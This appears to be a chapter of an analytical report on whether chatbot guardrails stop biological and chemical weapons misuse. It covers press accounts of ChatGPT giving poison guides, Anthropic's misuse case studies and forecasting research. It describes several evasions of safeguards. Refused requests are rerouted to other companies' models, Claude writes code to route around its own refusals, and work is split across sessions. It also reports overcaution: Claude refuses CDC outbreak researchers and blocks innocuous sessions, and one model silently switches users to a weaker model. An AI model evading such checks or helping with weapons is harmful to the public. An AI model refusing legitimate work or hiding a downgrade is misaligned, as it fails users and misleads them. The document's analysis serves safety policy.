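In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world, starting in the summer of 2025, had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that some had received step-by-step instructions. These people were apparently ordinary users, not testers. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, notes that the sources for the Journal's investigation included current and former employees of the leading AI companies. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests were about poisons.

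### Hundreds of requests to ChatGPT

Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". According to The Decoder, OpenAI employees said that even high-school biology students could follow some of the guides. That is an opinion about how clear the text was and doesn't show that a student could carry out the work. In Active Site's laboratory trial on making a virus, hardly any novices completed the core tasks with chatbots from the same period. But some poisons probably take far fewer steps, and in Sandberg and Nelson's model, unskilled people account for more of the danger when a project has few steps.

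The Journal's "hundreds" are people who asked, and the number who got a dangerous answer is unknown. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reads as if ChatGPT gave all of them workable answers, while The Decoder reports that only some got guides. The guardrail's success rate depends on how many did. If 500 people asked and 25 got an accurate answer, the guardrail stopped 95 per cent of them, but if 400 got one, it stopped only 20 per cent. Either figure would leave out anyone whose requests OpenAI never noticed.

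The users' motives are just as uncertain. Some may have been curious or testing whether ChatGPT would refuse. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) reports one case from the investigation that looks worse. A user asked a chatbot how to make ricin, a highly toxic substance, got a detailed guide, and then expressed a wish to kill their parents. A filter that checked only the first request could not have detected that wish, and a monitor that followed the conversation could have detected it only after the user had the guide.

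OpenAI banned the accounts but did not report them to law enforcement. Its test for reporting users is whether it identifies "an imminent and credible risk of harm", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. OpenAI also said that it trains its models to refuse requests for help with hurting people. A spokesperson told the Journal that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business.

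A banned user can open another account or use a different chatbot. Police could do more, but US law doesn't generally require companies to tell them. Common Dreams quotes Congressman Greg Casar's complaint that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". According to Digi.no, a bill that Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in May would make companies report evidence of dangerous threats. Companies would need to check flagged conversations before reporting them, because a classifier on a large service can raise thousands of false alarms a day.

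The investigation also raises doubts about how OpenAI judged the risk. The company released GPT-5 with extra safeguards because it treated the model's capability in biology and chemistry as "High". Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn, according to The Decoder. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models carry the High rating. In tests described in the investigation, Cisco's researchers got past the major chatbots' guardrails within five turns, so persistent users of other services could probably have had similar results.

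### What Anthropic found on its own service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents case studies of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of them involve research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm.

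| Subject of the research | What Claude helped with | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Editing research documents, after the first requests failed | Blocked the original grant application |
| Bird flu | Planning, data analysis and editing, on weak models | Blocked such work on stronger models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application | Let it through |
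| Animal venoms | A catalogue of compounds and software to optimise them | Let most of it through |
| Toxins | Redesigning toxins by computer and writing progress reports | Let most of it through |

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can contribute to vaccines, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute, so Anthropic's investigators looked further. They found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid its users' locations, and when Claude refused a request, it sent the request to a competitor's model.

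Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks that had hidden the users' location, and told government authorities and other AI companies. According to *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026), Anthropic said that it had disrupted every operation in its report, but this operator was back within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through new accounts and identities, and Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models. The operator had described this code to Claude as a way to reduce over-refusal.

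The classifier worked as intended, blocking the request and alerting Anthropic to a much larger operation. But it probably withheld little from the scientists, who could get answers from another company's model. This case shows why the share of people a guardrail stops should include only those who can't get similar help elsewhere.

The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says that the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use these, and that their help was mainly clerical. If so, the guardrail reduced how much Claude could add to the work but did not stop it. However, Anthropic doesn't describe any failed attempt to use a stronger model, and the researcher might have chosen the weaker ones because they were cheaper.

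In the other three cases, the classifiers let most or all of the work through, largely because Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and these scientists were experts studying subjects with obvious medical uses. In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The application was about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the proteins vague in official progress reports, which is suspicious but might be ordinary secrecy about unpublished work.

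Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. It might not have banned a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country. In Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calls the problem "an incredibly nuanced situation" and says nobody announces a plan to kill everyone. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

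The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The guardrails blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group had hidden its purpose and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project, an example of the composition problem. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that would work without Claude.

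These people had expertise and equipment, and they lacked time or programmers more than facts. The argument that dangerous information is already public doesn't fit them well, since nobody can look up a finished grant application or software written for their own rocket. But the cases are also poor evidence that guardrails work as barriers, because most of these users got substantial help before Anthropic stopped them.

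### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries because, it says, identifying them could expose them to harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that the company was uncertain about their aims. These are good reasons, but withholding the details also means that no independent virologist can read the conversations and judge how dangerous the research was or how much Claude contributed. Anthropic itself judged its product's help with bird flu to be clerical.

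Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It argues that classifiers alone cannot separate good uses from bad ones, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biology is through trusted access, which it is introducing. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the most believable parts of the report are those that embarrass the company, such as the operator's quick return and Claude's work on the code for avoiding its own refusals.

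OpenAI says one of its disclosures, about attempts to use ChatGPT for surveillance, is based on a "selection" of cases and is a "limited snapshot". The Journal's investigation depended less on what a company chose to publish, since it drew on employees and outside experts. But OpenAI still holds the conversations, and the public learned of them about a year after they began.

### Attacks in which someone consulted a chatbot

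Police can sometimes recover an attacker's chatbot conversations even if the company hasn't chosen to publish them. In January 2025, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. Investigators found that he had used ChatGPT to seek guidance on explosives and on evading the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT's responses contained information already public on the internet and included warnings against harmful or illegal activities. By that account, the guardrails added a warning but did not block the answers, and blocking them might only have sent him to a search engine.

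ASIS International reports that a 16-year-old who attacked a school in Finland in May 2025 had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto. A manifesto isn't dangerous information in the usual sense, and a filter for weapons instructions wouldn't be designed to block help with writing one. But account monitoring is supposed to detect months of conversation about a planned attack. He could have written a manifesto without a chatbot, though perhaps not with as much feedback.

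Also in 2025, Indian authorities arrested a doctor whom they accused of planning to attack crowded areas with a toxin made from beans. Inc., citing *The Indian Express*, says that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history, but doesn't say what ChatGPT told him or whether it refused. In January 2026, the British broadcaster LBC found that Grok could be prompted to give instructions for the same toxin, so a refusal by ChatGPT alone would have been little obstacle by then. The doctor's training would also have made it easier for him than for a typical novice to find and understand other sources.

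Some help is so ordinary that no guardrail could reasonably withhold it. Pearl cites a *New York Times* report that members of the armed group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then practised on them and used them in an attack. A chatbot that refused this question would also have to refuse thousands of hobbyists, and Pearl points out that a good motocross book would probably have helped the attackers too.

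These cases give critics some support, because in most of them the attacker could probably have found the information elsewhere. But the sample is small and unusual. It includes only cases in which the police had a suspect and a device or account to search, and journalists thought the chatbot worth mentioning. It could not include an attacker who gave up after the chatbot refused to help and never carried out a plan.

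### The hantavirus outbreak

Earlier in 2026, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tried to use Claude while tracing a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, but its restrictions reportedly got in their way. Digi.no says that the model refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen", much as a keyword filter would. Digital Trends says only that the restrictions interfered with work on information about a pathogen.

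Neither account includes a statement from the CDC or Anthropic, the number of questions Claude refused, or any information on whether the refusals slowed the investigation. The single word may also not have been the trigger. A classifier considers the whole message, and a message from someone tracing an outbreak would naturally contain many terms that also occur in dangerous requests. The researchers may have noticed only the one word that their refused questions had in common.

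Other users have described similar trouble. In the forum post *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, pell reported that Claude had flagged questions about a vaccine and offered to continue the chat with Sonnet 4. Someone pointed out in a reply that public-health researchers discuss vaccine design in published papers. The public-information argument thus also applies to legitimate users, who lose time when a chatbot withholds something they could have read in a journal.

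People responding to an outbreak have little time, so even a few wrong refusals may do more harm than the average rate of over-refusal suggests. The same worry made OpenAI's executives wary of frequent refusals, and Digital Trends reports that they had drug developers in mind as well as public health workers. The Journal's investigation includes complaints that one company's chatbot told some users how to make poisons and that another's hindered people trying to contain a disease.

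### Falling back to a weaker model

Developers have two main ways to reduce this drawback without removing the guardrail. One is to pass a flagged conversation to an older or less capable model instead of refusing. Claude Fable 5, for example, can hand a session to Opus 4.8. The user still gets an answer, and the developer withholds only what the stronger model would have added.

The earlier formula for open-weight models applies here, with the weaker model as the alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guardrail diverts nine in ten of the people who would misuse the chatbot to the weaker model, and that the stronger model multiplies their chance of success by 5 and the weaker one by 2. The guardrail prevents 0.9 × (1 − 2 ÷ 5), or 54 per cent, of successes. A plain refusal would prevent 72 per cent, but only if those people had nothing better than the internet. If the weaker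 model is on sale anyway, a plain refusal prevents almost no more successes than a fallback, because the user can select the weaker model. The bird-flu researcher used Sonnet 4, the same model that Claude offered to the person asking about vaccines.

A fallback still inconveniences users, mainly those who work near a dangerous subject. Anthropic says that Fable 5's guardrails trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes the experience of Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, who reported being switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session, even when he had typed only "hello!". Some people can therefore be almost entirely unable to use Fable 5 even though the average is low.

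That 5 per cent ceiling is also a hundred times the 0.05 per cent of traffic that Anthropic's researchers reported for their newer classifiers in January. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of sessions and the other a share of traffic, and Fable 5's guardrails cover a much wider range of biology. That wider coverage probably accounts for much of the difference, and Anthropic would need it to catch requests like those in the orthopoxvirus and toxin cases.

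Users also need to know when a fallback has happened. For some requests about developing advanced AI, Fable 5 originally switched to a weaker model without telling users, Fortune (2026) reported in June. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the switch visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, according to Fortune. The researchers' objection also applies to biology, where a scientist who doesn't know that a weaker model has answered may trust a mistake that the stronger one would not have made.

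### Letting vetted users through

The other remedy is trusted access. Anthropic offers selected organisations Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but not the same guardrails. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that these organisations include cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure, and that a programme for selected biology researchers was being introduced. OpenAI's programme gives approved researchers and organisations fewer automated restrictions, with more oversight in sensitive areas, according to IBTimes UK.

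The CDC is the easiest case for such a scheme because it is a government agency with an obvious need, and a developer can confirm who its staff are without guessing their motives. But the approval has to be in place before an outbreak, because staff who are tracing passengers can't wait three weeks for it.

Anthropic's cases show how determined people might get around vetting. Resellers shared access among many customers, and the operator of the chikungunya platform returned under new identities. A vetted laboratory could also lend its account to someone else. Anthropic therefore wants to combine information about users' institutions with enough stored data to detect misuse. That would reduce the privacy of approved users, some of whom may have unpublished results or patient details to protect.

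Vetting also requires someone to decide which institutions are legitimate. The scientists in Anthropic's report had credible employers, and several had state support. If they had applied openly from a permitted country, their credentials might have helped them get approved. Checking the institution would help mainly when the developer has already decided not to serve it or can also examine the particular project.

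### Who is missing from the record

Guardrails are supposed to work best on people who lose interest after a refusal. Someone who asks for a poison recipe, is refused and gives up will probably never appear in a newspaper or a threat report. Published cases consist largely of people who kept going or got an answer at the first attempt, so they tend to make guardrails look weaker than they are.

Undetected misuse biases the record the other way. The chikungunya platform used a service that doesn't retain conversations, and Anthropic learned much of what it knows about the project because the platform's developers also used ordinary accounts. OpenAI says people who misuse its models often combine them with other companies' models and conventional tools, so each company sees only part of what they do. No one else sees the conversations when a person runs an open-weight model at home.

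Ban counts don't reliably show how much misuse occurs. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for misuse related to cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks and investigators identified them. If the number doubled next year, misuse might have doubled, or the company might have become better at finding it. One person may also have held many of the accounts.

The absence of reported misuse also doesn't prove that a guardrail works. In Anthropic's September report, the only misuse involving its Fable or Mythos models was one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Fable's stronger guardrails and the restricted access to Mythos may be the reason. But Fable 5 came out only in June, late in the period the report covers, and successful misuse of it may have gone unnoticed.

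In a rare recorded case of someone giving up, Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, was trying to train its own models on the answers of American ones and wanted Fable 5's cybersecurity skills. According to Anthropic, the guardrails made the answers so much less useful that Zhipu abandoned the attempt. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged their guardrails to be weaker. Anthropic could see this only because part of the work stayed on its own service.

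When a chatbot refuses a weapons question, its developer could systematically record whether the user stops, rewords the request or tries a weaker model. Developers could publish the totals without revealing anyone's conversation. This would give the first real estimate of how many people a refusal stops on one service, but it would miss those who switched to a rival's chatbot unless the companies compared their records.

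## What forecasters expect guardrails to achieve

Nobody has measured how much guardrails lower the chance of a catastrophe, so the only figures are people's estimates. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute collected some for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", people who had done well in tournaments for predicting world events.

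Each participant estimated the chance that human action would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do and what safeguards were in place. The table gives the experts' median answers.

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
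| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Without the risk added by AI, such an epidemic would have a 0.3 per cent chance of happening each year, or about once in 330 years. AI would raise that to 1.25 per cent, or once in 80 years, and safeguards would lower it to 0.4 per cent, or once in 250. On these figures, safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 0.4 per cent soon after a figure of 1.5 per cent, which makes the fall look slightly larger, but the two figures belong to different scenarios.

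### Several safeguards in one estimate

The forecasters' 0.4 per cent figure is based on two measures being in place together. Developers would keep leading models closed, so that nobody could download them, and protect them against jailbreaks. Major economies would require companies selling synthetic DNA to check their customers and look for suspicious orders. Building a virus from its genetic sequence requires that DNA, so screening could stop someone who had got past every guardrail or had never used a chatbot.

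We therefore can't tell how much of the fall the experts would credit to guardrails. Suppose the measures on models removed half of the added risk and DNA screening removed three quarters of what was left. The total risk would be 0.42 per cent. If the measures on models removed only a tenth and screening removed seven eighths of the rest, the total would be 0.41 per cent. Both round to the experts' answer, but guardrails contribute far more in the first case.

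Even an estimate for the first measure alone would assume an end to open release as well as guardrails. That is a large assumption, because people refused by Claude can download Kimi K3. The estimate also depends on how strong a guardrail the experts had in mind. If they imagined one that almost never fails, they were too optimistic about present systems, since AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried.

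### A threshold that AI had already crossed

Most participants thought AI would not match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already matched them by April 2025. Read literally, the experts' answers would now imply a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

The 1.5 per cent may instead describe a world where AI is progressing faster in general, and the test score is only one sign of that. Someone who expects a result in the 2030s and is told to assume it by early 2026 will probably infer that AI is advancing much faster than they had thought, and raise their estimate for that reason too.

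A later survey by the same institute, held after o3's result, fits this reading. Its median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, although the question was slightly broader, so its participants evidently did not think the risk had already risen fivefold. However, the two surveys had different mixes of participants, and some people in the second may not have known about o3.

### Predictions of the laboratory trial

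In that later survey, Parry, Williams and colleagues also asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial of novices, a prediction that could soon be checked (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 2026). The table gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. The last column is the chatbot figure divided by the internet figure.

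| | Internet only | Internet and chatbot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' predictions were closest to the actual success rates, followed by those of biosecurity experts and then virologists. Virologists may have been furthest off because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it is to learn. With groups this small, none of the differences was statistically significant.

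For guardrails, the ratio matters more than the success rates, because it corresponds to r in the earlier formula, the factor by which a chatbot multiplies a person's chance of success. The forecasters did better on this ratio than their success rate forecasts suggest. Their ratio of 2.3 is within the trial's 95 per cent confidence interval, which extends to 2.62. The trial showed that they had overestimated novices, but it was too small to show that they had greatly overestimated how much chatbots help. The virologists' ratio of 1.3 is close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimated for the core tasks. This comparison is rough, since dividing one median by another is not the same as asking each person for a ratio.

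Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The result surprised most of them but changed their view of the risk only a little, which is reasonable if they thought most of the risk came from people other than novices with chatbots.

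The forecasters' answers to questions about risk also moved closer together. The middle half of their initial estimates ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues suggest that the forecasters came to agree more because they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Agreement that comes from seeing other forecasts is weaker evidence of progress, because people often move towards a group's view without learning anything new about the subject.

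### What a fivefold uplift would mean

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 per cent of the chatbot group and 5 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, the median estimate of outbreak risk roughly doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate was 1.3 per cent.

A simple model fits these answers. Suppose that one part of the risk grows in proportion to novices' success and that the rest stays fixed:

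0.3 = fixed part + novice part

0.7 = fixed part + (5 × novice part)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 0.4 = 4 × novice part, so the novice part is 0.1 and the fixed part is 0.2. If novices' success rose tenfold, the model would give 0.2 + (10 × 0.1) = 1.2 per cent, close to the forecasters' 1.3 per cent.

On this reading, the forecasters attribute about two thirds of the original risk to things that a novice's chatbot doesn't affect. Their question covered accidental as well as deliberate releases, and a guardrail against weapons requests does little to prevent an accident in a professional laboratory. States and trained attackers presumably account for some of that two thirds too.

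The model also gives a rough idea of what the forecasters' answers imply for guardrails, although Parry and colleagues did not ask about guardrails here. If a guardrail kept nine novices in ten from getting the chatbot's help, the novice part of the risk would be 0.1 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5), or 0.14 per cent, and the total would be 0.34 per cent instead of 0.7. The guardrail would remove 72 per cent of novices' successes, as in the earlier calculation, but only about half of the total risk. That share would be smaller if better chatbots also helped experts, who are more likely to get past the guardrail.

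The forecasters did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. Once they knew the 2025 result, their median prediction for the chatbot group was 7 per cent in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent in a repeat in 2030.

### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of research published before December 2025, is the closest thing to an expert consensus on guardrails. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with members nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The contributors did not vote on the findings, and the panel gave only technical feedback. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government.

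Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards have improved but "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts". Users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into parts. According to the review, filters on requests and answers are very effective at reducing misuse, though some attacks defeat them, and combining several layers makes a system more robust. The review also describes data filtering as promising and current unlearning methods as fragile.

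The review says that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before but still at a relatively high rate, and illustrates this with developers' own figures for prompt injection. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of another person's AI agent. Someone who wants weapons instructions from a chatbot attacks it directly, so those figures are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. AISI's comparison of two models' biological safeguards is more relevant, and it also found that safeguards had improved but were still not secure.

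The review partly supports the idea that an imperfect barrier stops casual users. It says many people lack the skill or motivation to strip safeguards from an open-weight model, and that removing a model from the main download sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. These are judgements about likely behaviour, not measurements.

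Experts disagree more about the danger that guardrails are meant to reduce. Some think chatbots make it somewhat easier to develop a biological or chemical weapon than the internet alone does. Others stress that a novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. The review also describes a debate about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices, the group that guardrails are most likely to stop.

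The review is already out of date on uplift. It said that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggested AI could help substantially more than the internet alone, but that larger studies were needed to confirm this. Active Site has since run a larger trial, which did not confirm it.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss "marginal risk", the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. This concept refines the argument that the information is public anyway. They warn that small increases can accumulate. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5 per cent, the total rises by 63 per cent, although each developer could truthfully say that its own model changed little. They make this point about open-weight models, but it applies equally to a company that weakens its guardrail because a rival's is already weak.

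The review does not estimate how much misuse guardrails prevent. It says that evidence about how well they work in real use is limited and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasts can account for factors that no single trial measures. Estimating the chance of an epidemic means judging how many people would try to start one, whether they could get the materials, whether the police would catch them and whether the virus would spread. Someone has to combine these judgments, and a forecaster who gives a number at least lets others challenge the result.

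But such epidemics are so rare that a decade without one would tell us little about which estimate was right, or whether safeguards had made the difference. The chance of such a decade is 97 per cent if the true risk is 0.3 per cent a year, and still 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent.

A median also does not show how much forecasters disagree. If five forecasters say 0.005, 0.05, 0.3, 1 and 5 per cent, their median is 0.3 per cent but their average is about 1.3 per cent. A government that used the median to set its prevention budget might therefore spend much less than one that used the average. Small changes in wording can also matter. The 2025 study counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, while the 2026 study also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage.

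The forecasters' record on AI is mixed, and their two best-documented errors were in opposite directions. In the first study, they expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test. In the second, they expected novices with chatbots to do far better in a laboratory than the novices did. A forecast of misuse depends on both what models can answer and what beginners can do with the answers, and there is no reason to think that the errors cancel out.

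The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions that 169 people had made in 2022, on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, which gives little reason to trust one group over the other. The 15 people who best predicted the result of Active Site's trial also disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak. They had a somewhat lower median estimate, 0.18 per cent before they saw the result, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent.
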